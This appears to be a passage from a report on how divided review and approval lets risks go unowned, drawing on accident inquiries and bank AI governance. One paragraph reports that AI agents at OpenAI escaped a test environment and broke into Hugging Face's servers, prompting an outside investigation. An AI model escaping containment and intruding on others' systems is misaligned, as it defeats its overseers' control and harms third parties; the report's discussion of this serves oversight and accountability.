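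Hospitals provide some evidence, because many require two nurses to check high-risk drugs. *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* (2024), an article by the consultancy Human Reliability, cites a study by Westbrook and colleagues (2021) in which nurses carried out over 90% of the required double checks, but only 1% of the checks were independent. Usually the second nurse already knew the first one's answer. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research, also warns that a completed record does not prove that an independent check took place. The obstacles it lists include interruptions, heavy workloads and the belief that the check isn't needed.

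Results from other professions are similar. Cymek reports that some studies find slightly more cancers when two radiologists read the same mammograms, while others find no difference. Mosier and colleagues (2001) found that two-person crews of professional pilots noticed no more autopilot failures than pilots flying alone. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan et al., 2023) reviewed research from high-risk industries outside healthcare and found few studies, none of which showed that two people detected more errors than one. Formal duties evidently don't guarantee that a second check adds much. But these studies mostly measured errors, not effort, so they can't distinguish loafing from haste or from two experts making the same honest mistake.

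Review gates differ from all of these double checks because each reviewer has a different job. Loafing is stronger when people's contributions duplicate one another, so a security reviewer who is the only person checking access rights probably works as hard as if there were no other gates. The experiments are more relevant where reviewers' jobs overlap, as when both privacy reviewers and model testers could examine a memory feature. When a risk falls outside everyone's job, a reviewer is more like a bystander. A signature makes each reviewer identifiable, much like the individual feedback in Cymek's 2018 experiments, but only for the part they signed for, and reviewers don't get feedback on faults they weren't asked to find.

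### Sagan on extra safeguards

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that adding guards to nuclear sites can make them less secure. One of his reasons is loafing. Another is that the backup can itself cause the failure, since every new guard is also a possible thief. If 1 guard in 1,000 would help to steal nuclear material, a force of 100 has a 10% chance of including at least one such person, and a force of 200 has an 18% chance. Review gates have a milder version of this problem, because each reviewer who needs to see customers' records is one more person who could leak them.

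Sagan's remaining reason is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected. The council's product team did this when it removed the summary screen because the lawyers had written a notice. A whole company can also overcompensate. If a new gate halves the chance that a risky launch causes harm, but managers then approve three times as many risky launches, the expected harm rises by half.

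Sagan explains how an extra safeguard can backfire, but not how often this happens. In the 2024 experiments, a second inspector improved detection considerably. Sagan's argument is strongest against adding a gate whose reviewers repeat earlier work, especially if everyone else relaxes because of it.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed in 1985 that a problem can go unraised even if everyone understands it and wants somebody to raise it. In his "volunteer's dilemma", each of *n* people gains *b* if at least one of them acts, and nothing if nobody does. Anyone who acts loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*.

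Suppose that they all decide at once, without seeing what the others do, and that each stays silent with the same probability *s*. Acting brings *b* − *c* for certain. Staying silent brings *b* unless all the others stay silent too, so it is worth *b*(1 − *s*ⁿ⁻¹) on average. In equilibrium the two must be equal, because otherwise everyone would switch to the better one. This gives *s*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*, and the chance that all *n* people stay silent is

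*s*ⁿ = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

If acting uses up a fifth of the benefit it brings, a person alone will act, because acting still leaves them better off than doing nothing.

| Number of people | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

The burden of acting matters more than the number of people. With five people, halving that burden reduces the chance that nobody acts from 13% to 6%, while raising it to half of the benefit increases the chance to 42%. The game also has equilibria in which one person always acts and the others rely on that, but the group needs a way to settle who that person is.

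People only partly follow Diekmann's model. When Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had people play the game in groups of different sizes, individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the model predicts. But the chance that nobody volunteered fell as groups grew, whereas the model predicts that it rises. The 13% therefore illustrates the incentive and shouldn't be used as a forecast.

When applied to review gates, the model predicts silence only if reviewers cannot see each other's work, either because they work in parallel or because the file records that earlier teams approved but not what they examined. Suppose instead that five reviewers act in turn and each can see what the earlier ones did. If the first four have said nothing, the fifth gets *b* − *c* by raising the problem and nothing by staying silent, and so should raise it. The earlier reviewers can foresee this and leave the problem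 to the fifth, but someone still raises it.

Even a last reviewer who sees everything might stay silent, for reasons the model leaves out. The model assumes that everyone knows the problem is real, but four earlier approvals may suggest that it isn't, just as the actors' calm in the smoky room suggested there was no danger. The model also assumes that everyone has the same amount to lose and gain by speaking up. The last reviewer before a launch may have to delay a product that many colleagues are waiting for, mostly for the benefit of customers.

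### Where AI developers think their job ends

Interviews with AI engineers suggest that many don't think it's their job to raise wider risks. David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Guidelines on responsible AI often tell engineers to consider how their systems might harm people, but the engineers frequently thought that they lacked both the power and the knowledge to do this, or that it wasn't their responsibility. Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that a developer can use without knowing how they work inside. Modular parts save a lot of effort, but their makers may never learn what others build with them. Engineers could thus see a possible harm as something for the person before or after them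 in the chain to deal with.

Some practitioners do take on risks outside their job, often to their own disadvantage. Rakova and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. Much of the work depended on motivated individuals who went beyond their formal roles, and companies' performance targets often did not reward it. Organisations also tended to act only after bad publicity or other outside pressure. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, these companies relied on volunteers without reducing the personal disadvantages of volunteering.

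The more recent *AI LEGO* (2025) points to a practical obstacle. In design sessions with eight practitioners, Wu and colleagues found that engineers rarely passed on their early design choices in a form that non-technical colleagues could use to look for harms. If a lawyer never learns that the assistant files claims from memory, they cannot feel responsible for what it files.

These are small studies of people who agreed to talk, and most of the participants built systems or promoted good practice rather than approving releases. The studies show how people explain the limits of their responsibility, but can't show how often somebody noticed a serious risk and left it to a colleague.

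### The cost of raising a concern

A reviewer who raises a problem in somebody else's area must spend time learning about that area, may turn out to be wrong, and may annoy both the team that owns the product and the team that was supposed to check it. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees in various industries, and 85% had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. Common reasons were fear of looking like a troublemaker and the belief that speaking up would change nothing. Widder and colleagues found something similar in *It's About Power* (2023), based on a survey of 115 people who work in software and interviews with 21. Many had recognised an ethical problem but could not resolve it, and worries about money or job security held some of them back.

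A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge these drawbacks. In July 2026 the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It brought in METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

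According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose details or link the decision to METR (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI also denied having abandoned its safety commitments.

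Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They say they stayed within their jobs and that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the METR investigation during the investigation itself. Korbak says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was how he communicated with METR. Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email. She says the company had granted her this access for recruiting and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says senior people at OpenAI knew about this work and supported it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

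Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The three say that dealing with outsiders was part of their work, so the case isn't a simple example of reviewers punished for going beyond their assigned part of the review. But colleagues who remain at the company have to guess how risky such work is, and even a fully justified dismissal can make it seem riskier if they don't know the reasons for it. Korbak and colleagues say that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, which is plausible but comes from one side of the dispute. Their letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that at the end of October, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked the company's chief executive, Sam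 Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

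## What have accident investigations found about divided approval?

Accident investigators often have access to internal evidence like that which outsiders lacked in the OpenAI dispute. After a fatal crash or fire, they can read the drafts, minutes and signatures behind an approval and ask the people who signed it what they thought their colleagues were checking.

### Reason, Vaughan and Leveson

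The psychologist James Reason argued in the 1990s that most causes of a large accident are in place long before it happens. Designers, managers and regulators make decisions that leave weaknesses in a system, which Reason called latent conditions because they may do no harm for years, until an operator's mistake or a technical fault sets them off. In what is often called the Swiss cheese model, an organisation has several layers of defence, every layer has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. If Reason is right, investigators should find a hole in every gate that a fatal fault passed, and some of those holes should have existed long before the accident.

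The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, when a seal in a booster rocket failed and seven astronauts died. Engineers had seen damage to these seals after earlier flights and had reported it through a formal chain of reviews, in which each level received a shorter account than the level below. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the weather was too cold. Their managers overruled them, and the officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for how specialisation and reporting rules can stop people from understanding a danger even when nobody is hiding it. If review gates work the same way, the crucial information will often be on file, but not in a form the reviewers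 can use.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer, sees accidents as failures of control. Managers, regulators, pilots and software can all be controllers. Each has to keep a process within safe limits, relying on a picture of it that may be wrong or out of date. An accident can therefore happen without any part breaking. When several controllers share a process, there may be gaps that none of them covers, and overlaps where each leaves the work to another or they give conflicting orders. While an investigator using Reason's theory would look for the hole in each gate, one using Leveson's would ask what each approver believed about the system and whether anyone told them when it changed.

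### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff, one from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and the other from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a software function called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to false sensor readings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation in the United States, asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to examine how it had approved the flight controls. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

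The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, but it had delegated much of the checking to a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people who acted on the FAA's behalf. An FAA office of 45 people, 24 of them engineers, supervised this unit and checked whatever the FAA had not delegated. At first that included the safety documents on MCAS, but the FAA later delegated those too. A separate FAA board decided what training pilots would need. Within Boeing, the team that designed each system also assessed its safety, and the company relied heavily on its chief pilot or test pilots to judge how the systems worked together.

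Boeing assumed that pilots would correct any mistake MCAS made, taking one second to notice the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by 0.27 degrees per second, so a false activation would move it by about 1.1 degrees before the pilots responded. Boeing also assumed that they would restore the aircraft's balance after each activation, so several false activations would be no worse than one. But the four seconds came from guidance for test flights, where pilots know which fault to expect. The panel found no studies supporting the figure, and FAA studies of general-aviation pilots had found that some took minutes to recognise and respond to a malfunction.

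FAA staff depended on documents that described an earlier version of MCAS. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds after flight tests showed that the aircraft's handling near a stall was unacceptable. The safety assessment covered revision C of the software requirements. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the certified aircraft used revision E. Boeing didn't update the assessment because it considered high speed the critical case. The panel saw no documented safety analysis of the later revisions.

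Boeing's analysis of sensor failures had a similar weakness. It covered only the worst combination, in which the reading of the wing's angle to the airflow was lost on one side of the aircraft and false on the other. Boeing already rated this combination as catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore did not cover what a single false reading could do once MCAS was installed.

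Nobody at the FAA was well placed to notice the problem with MCAS. The MAX was legally a variant of an older 737, so many of its certification documents were revisions of old ones, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The panel found that some FAA staff knew about MCAS but that the information had gone to "disconnected groups". The training board was not fully aware of MCAS because Boeing had removed it from the draft pilot manual. This scattering of information is close to what Vaughan's theory predicts.

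The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that MCAS was not evaluated "as a complete and integrated function" in the certification documents. It believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, though it did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities use. It also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA.

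One of its findings closely matches the problem with the council's gates. Under the rule for changed products, reviewers had to assess the parts of the aircraft that had changed and the areas those changes affected. The panel found that this process had been followed, but the process did not require anyone to analyse every interaction across the aircraft, and it dealt poorly with the cumulative effect of many changes.

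Headlines about the 737 MAX differed on who was at fault. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) emphasised what Boeing had failed to tell the regulator, while Shepardson and Freed's *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (2019) emphasised the regulator's inadequate review. Both accounts are consistent with the findings.

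### The Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the British reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a later speech, he said that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire, because they could not reach it and no automatic system covered that part of the aircraft (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

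The review's executive summary, which a training company has reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The danger had built up over two decades, as the manufacturer fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969 and its successor added another in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. These changes were latent conditions in Reason's sense. Together they created an interaction risk, because the fire needed both the escaped fuel and the hot duct.

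From September 2002, regulations required military aircraft to have a safety case. Three organisations shared the work on the Nimrod's safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, which included identifying and assessing the hazards. A project team at the Ministry of Defence managed the work, signed off BAE's work and dealt with the outstanding risks in a third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser and also signed off BAE's work.

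People in all three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they came to treat the safety case as paperwork. The project team and QinetiQ also believed that BAE had finished its part. BAE encouraged this belief at handover meetings in 2004, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. The project team signed off without reading BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off without reading any of them.

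BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was among them. The project team later wrongly classed it as "tolerable". A duct on another Nimrod had burst in November 2004, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The file therefore listed the risk that killed the crew, but none of the three organisations had assessed it properly.

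Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. He held three managers at BAE, three members of the project team and two people at QinetiQ primarily responsible for their organisations' failures. He also criticised two senior figures who had overseen cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, which aimed to reduce certain costs by 20% in five years. A chapter of the review, reproduced by the veterans' association UKMAMS OBA, describes how managers failed to act on a 1998 warning about falling resources and growing demands. Like Thompson, Haddon-Cave examined what particular people had done instead of blaming only the leaders or only the institutions.

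BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failures to apply its own procedures and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, the company also said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". Most of the wreckage disappeared, but investigators had photographs and recordings, and British and American accident experts confirmed the main conclusions of the original military inquiry.

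### Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. During a refurbishment that ended in 2016, builders had covered the tower with aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The refurbishment of Grenfell Tower* (2024) finds that the choice of these panels was the main reason the fire spread so quickly.

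Several firms and one public authority had a say in the design. The architects, Studio E, were the lead designers and stamped drawings by Harley, the cladding subcontractor, as conforming to the design. Exova, the fire engineers, was supposed to provide a fire safety strategy for the refurbished building but never completed it. The main contractor, Rydon, was responsible under its contract for all of the design and construction. The local council's building control department had to check the plans against the building regulations.

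Their responsibilities overlapped in Leveson's sense, and each of them relied on someone else. Harley assumed that Studio E had made sure the specifications met the legal requirements. Studio E's architects thought that Harley was responsible for its own designs, and Rydon also left these matters to Harley. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap* reports that the architect Bruce Sounes told the inquiry that building control was "primarily responsible for confirming compliance". But the building control surveyor, John Hoban, said that his colleagues would accept the relevant product certificates "without question", according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 16*. Hoban was reviewing 130 projects at once, according to the same publication's *Austerity measures left council inspector who approved Grenfell ‘reviewing 130 projects’*.

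Nobody properly examined how the panels would behave in a fire. The first page of their certificate appeared to give them a good fire rating, but a later section excluded panels in the colour and finish used at Grenfell from that rating. The certificate also showed that a fire-retardant version existed. Sounes received the certificate in April 2014 but did not read all of it carefully. His colleague Neil Crawford thought it unlikely that he himself had looked at it.

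The government's guidance also had a gap. One paragraph set a standard for the external surface of a wall, and another required the insulation in tall buildings to be of limited combustibility, but the inquiry concluded that neither covered the core of a composite panel. Only the more general requirements did, including the legal requirement that external walls "adequately resist the spread of fire". A reviewer could therefore check a panel against both specific paragraphs and still miss the material that made it dangerous.

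Building control might have noticed the problem if it had seen the whole design. But Studio E sent it outdated or inaccurate drawings, then added information piecemeal, and never gave it a complete account of the materials in the wall. When Harley asked where to put the barriers that stop fire spreading through the cavities behind the cladding, Crawford relayed messages between Harley and Exova without dealing with the question himself.

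The Grenfell Tower Inquiry rejected Studio E's narrow view of its job because the firm's contract required it to try to ensure that all designs met the legal requirements. The Inquiry also found that Rydon "bears considerable responsibility for the fire". None of Rydon's staff had substantive knowledge of the building regulations, so the company could not tell whether its subcontractors' work complied. Neither Rydon nor Studio E seems to have properly understood what it was responsible for.

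The inquiry also accused the companies that made the panels and insulation of "systematic dishonesty" about their products. Arconic, whose French subsidiary made the panels, has denied misleading anyone. Dezeen's *Grenfell Tower* adds that the inquiry found that the government was well aware of the danger from combustible cladding. The inquiry could not rule on whether anyone had committed a crime.

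### Committees without decisions at General Motors

A risk can also lack an owner after many people have discussed it. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, a small car made by General Motors (GM), turned too easily out of the "run" position, which stalled the car and disabled its airbags. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, told the US Senate that a single engineer had approved a switch far below the company's own specification (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). Other engineers knew about the stalling, but those who investigated it in 2004 and 2005 did not realise the airbags would fail too, so they did not treat it as a safety defect. This let cost influence decisions where it should have been irrelevant (MPR News, *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*, 2014).

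GM engineers put possible fixes for the faulty ignition switch before two committees in November 2004, but no action followed, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*. Employees used the term "GM nod" for when everyone agrees to a plan, leaves the room and does nothing. Valukas, who led GM's internal investigation, found that the problem had gone through so many committees that it was impossible to tell who had made a decision, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* quotes the conclusion: "Although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility". GM did not recall the cars until 2014, after people had died in crashes in which the airbags did not open.

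### Unowned risks and failed owners

These cases are messier than the council's, because at least one reviewer in each did not do the assigned job well, and in most of them somebody concealed something.

The 737 MAX comes closest to being a case of a risk without an owner. Boeing as a company was responsible for delivering a safe aircraft, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review could not identify an independent group at Boeing that coordinated the safety analysis of different systems. The danger from MCAS depended on software, sensors, cockpit alarms and pilot training, which separate groups handled. Deception also played a part. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about MCAS. (A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022.) The group was responsible for training requirements, and the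 FAA might have required better training if the pilots had been frank, but Boeing's safety assessment would still have stopped at revision C.

In the Nimrod case, the ministry's project team was in charge of the risk and failed to manage it. The team had hazard H73 on its list and the authority to classify it, but classified it wrongly. Structural secrecy is a poor explanation here, because BAE misled the team by deliberately keeping quiet about the unresolved hazards, and the team could have found them by reading the reports.

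At Grenfell, the contract made Rydon, a company rather than a named person, responsible for the risk, but its staff did not know enough to manage it. A contract can settle who must pay for a failure without giving anyone the knowledge to prevent it. The inquiry remarked that Rydon's contractual responsibility to its client was no comfort to the tower's residents.

GM's switch seems to be a risk that had no owner and persisted for years even though it was visible. Concealment made it last longer, because the engineer who had approved the switch changed it in 2006 without changing the part number and later denied having done so. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, disputes part of Valukas's account. It says GM's senior committees decided in May 2004 to recall some other vehicles for stalling alone. If so, GM already had people who could recognise stalling as a safety defect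 and act on it, so the engineers' misunderstanding is a weaker excuse for the company.

These failures need different remedies. Assigning an owner for the risk might have helped at GM, but the Nimrod's project team needed to read the reports it already had. Reviewers who may be misled by a supplier need access to the underlying evidence, whoever owns the risk.

### How far to trust the inquiries

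All four investigations began because people had died, so they aren't evidence of how often divided approval works. Its record in aviation is very good. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the world's airlines had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and US airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years. Most of those flights were on aircraft that authorities had approved by dividing and delegating the work.

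None of the four inquiries counted how many successful projects had equally fragmented reviews, so they cannot show how strongly fragmented review predicts an accident. Suppose that 1 aircraft design in 100 has a deadly hidden fault, and that disconnected groups reviewed it. If disconnected groups also reviewed 90 of the 99 sound designs, a design reviewed this way has a 1.1% chance (1 in 91) of a deadly fault, compared with 1% for all designs. If they reviewed only 9 of the sound designs, the chance is 10%. An investigator who studies only the faulty design cannot tell which is the case.

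Hindsight is another problem, because people who know how an episode ended tend to think the ending was more predictable than it was, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975. Paul Hyett, the architectural expert at the Grenfell inquiry, first wrote that an architect could reasonably have relied on the front page of the panels' certificate. Under questioning, he agreed that a competent architect would have read further. The inquiry was not surprised, since such a certificate is meant to be read as a whole. But if an expert needed prompting after the fire, some competent architects might well have made the same mistake before it.

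Investigators also tend to look for the causes their theories predict. Haddon-Cave devoted a chapter to accident theory and compared the loss of the Nimrod to the Challenger disaster, so the fit between his findings and those theories is not independent evidence for the theories. The inquiries' powers also differed. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, notes that the Nimrod Review had no statutory powers, worked in Ministry of Defence offices and had some ministry staff, though he considers its conclusions clearly independent. GM commissioned its own investigation, which covered more than 350 interviews and 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*, but GM defined the question the investigators had to answer.

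Statements about what would have prevented an accident are the weakest part of these reports. Haddon-Cave was certain that a good safety case would have saved XV230, while the panel on the 737 MAX wrote only that closer involvement by the FAA would "likely" have improved the design. Findings that rest on documents from before the accident are much stronger, because they would hold even if no aircraft had crashed. For example, Boeing's safety assessment stopped at revision C, and QinetiQ signed without reading the reports.

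### Software that changes every week

The finding about outdated approvals is probably even more relevant to AI products than to aircraft. Certifying an aircraft such as the 737 MAX takes about five years, and people still lost track of a change between revisions. An AI assistant may change every week. Suppose the company treats every change as minor, but each has a 1% chance of invalidating an earlier approval. The chance that at least one change does so within 52 weeks is 1 − 0.99⁵², or 41%. The 1% is only an illustration, but when changes are frequent, a small error rate in deciding which ones need review can matter a lot.

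Safety cases have the same weakness if nobody updates them. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists faults that Haddon-Cave found in safety cases, including that they were "not living documents" and were written to confirm that a platform was safe. Reviewing only what has changed since the previous version, as the FAA's rule allowed, is also tempting for a company that releases a new model every few months. Each comparison may look reassuring even if the tenth version is very different from the first.

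Companies make the same assumption Boeing made about pilots when their AI products rely on a person to catch mistakes. Test pilots knew which fault was coming. People in a trial of an AI assistant may likewise be alert because they know the company is testing it, but a busy customer may approve whatever the assistant proposes. The council's lawyers made a similar assumption when they told residents to check their claims.

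Other features of these cases apply less well to AI. A company can often restore last week's software within hours, while GM had to recall about 2.6 million cars and nobody can quickly replace the walls of a tower block. Software companies can also release a change to a small group of users first. Many AI errors are frequent and fairly small, so a company could compare error rates after different kinds of review. Accident investigators can seldom do this with rare disasters, and an AI company would have little more data than they do on a rare and severe harm.

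Fast correction also depends on someone noticing the problem and having the authority to act. GM's own databases held information that could have helped link the switch to the airbags. People outside the company made the connection as early as 2007, but GM did not recall the cars until 2014.

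## How do organisations that deploy AI divide up the approval?

Companies and public bodies that deploy AI often buy it from a supplier or build it on another company's model. They can't inspect it the way they could inspect their own software, so their reviewers rely heavily on documents, contracts and tests from outside. Banks have some of the longest experience with this kind of review, because US regulators were already asking them to check their mathematical models independently in 2011.

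### One request at a bank

Suppose the head of small-business lending at an American bank wants to buy an assistant that drafts credit memos. A credit memo summarises a company's finances and proposes loan terms, and a loan officer uses it to decide whether to lend. *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model* (Mills, Bickford and colleagues, 2026) gives a request for such an assistant as an example of one that needs a thorough review.

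The lending team starts the request by filling in an intake form about what the assistant does, whose data it uses and what could go wrong. The answers determine which departments review the request, though at this point the bank's only information comes from the people who want the product. *Designing AI Governance Structures* (Spink and Davis, 2025), a report from the University of Technology Sydney, recommends one intake process and one register for all AI uses, so that no system escapes oversight.

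Job titles and duties differ between banks, but the reviews might look like this.

| Gate | Main evidence | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | What borrower data the assistant reads, where the supplier stores them and for how long | Privacy officer |
| Security | The supplier's security audit and a list of the bank systems the assistant can reach | Head of security |
| Legal and compliance | Lending and discrimination law, sample memos, limits on liability | Senior lawyer |
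| Procurement | Price, the supplier's finances, terms for service and updates | Purchasing manager |
| Model validation | The supplier's technical documents and a test on 300 past loans | Head of validation |
| AI committee | A two-page summary of the other reviews | Committee chair |

The committee sees only a summary, and some important facts are known to only one department. The purchasing manager knows that the supplier may replace the underlying model at 30 days' notice, but the validators tested only the current model and haven't read the contract. The validators checked whether the memos were accurate, but not whether a busy loan officer would notice an inaccurate one.

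### The three lines model

Many large organisations, including most big banks, use the "three lines" model to decide who owns a risk like this. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published a well-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020.

The first line is the people who run the business, and they own the risks that come with it. At the bank, the head of lending is responsible for bad loans, whether a person or an AI drafted the memos. The second line is specialists in areas such as risk and compliance, who set rules, give advice and challenge the first line. Internal auditors form the third line. They check independently whether the other two are doing their work, and report to the board.

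Approval from the second line therefore does not make the second line responsible for the risk. The validators are approvers, and the head of lending remains the risk owner, at least on paper. But if only the IT department can switch the assistant off and only the purchasing manager hears from the supplier, the head of lending is accountable for a risk they can't control.

In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security and blurred responsibilities. Staff in risk and compliance had often lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money. AI adds another difficulty because some departments belong to more than one line. Spink and Davis point out that IT teams often lead the adoption of AI, which creates a conflict of interest if the same team also oversees it.

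### What replaced SR 11-7

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, applied similar ideas to models in guidance known as SR 11-7. The guidance described a "model owner" who is ultimately accountable for a model's use and performance.

In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which keeps the main steps of the older approach. Validators judge whether a model's design, assumptions and data make sense, and compare its outputs with what later happened. Someone then monitors whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. People who challenge a model need expertise, independence and enough standing to get it changed. Validation normally comes before first use, but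 a bank with an urgent need can start earlier if it limits the model's use or watches it more closely.

The agencies also recommend assessing the combined risk of all of a bank's models, including how the models depend on each other or share data and assumptions. Few other review processes address this interaction risk directly.

The new text is weaker on ownership, however. The agencies have dropped the term "model owner" and instead recommend that banks identify the people responsible for key activities, such as validation and monitoring. A bank could do this for every activity and still have no one responsible for the result. Like SR 11-7, the new guidance is not law, but the agencies now state that failing to follow it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law.

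The guidance does not cover the lending assistant, because a footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. It applies to the bank's statistical credit scores but not to the assistant's memo on the same borrower. The agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls for such systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

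The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its bank examiners. (Following an executive order, it uses the term "super intelligence" for AI in general.) The framework is concerned mainly with what a system can do and how much harm a failure would cause, rather than how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may, but need not, appoint accountable executives and an owner for each use, and require approval at important points in a system's life.

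The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. The advantage is that people who already own credit or compliance risks keep them when AI is involved. But an error in a credit memo can be a credit risk if the borrower defaults, a compliance risk if such errors mostly affect one ethnic group, and an operational risk if a software update caused it. Three departments could each see the error as mainly another's problem, and the framework does not require banks to add up their AI risks across categories.

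Bank examiners are paying more attention to AI. By June 2026, regulators had begun to ask about it in routine examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators published questions and risk tiers for their examiners (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

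Long experience of being regulated doesn't seem to guarantee that an organisation controls AI well. Australia's prudential regulator, APRA (2026), warned banks, insurers and pension funds that their governance, risk management and assurance were not keeping pace with their adoption of AI. APRA had examined a group of large institutions that it selected in late 2025, so its findings can't show how common the weaknesses are among smaller firms.

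### Who is said to own AI risk

Surveys find that no one department usually has the main responsibility for AI governance. The International Association of Privacy Professionals surveyed 670 people worldwide for a 2025 report, which Spink and Davis summarise. The departments that most often had the main responsibility were privacy (22%), legal and compliance (22%), IT (17%) and data governance (10%). The respondents probably came from organisations where privacy teams are prominent, so the figure for privacy may be too high. A privacy team can also run the whole approval process without being accountable for the system's results, such as bad loans.

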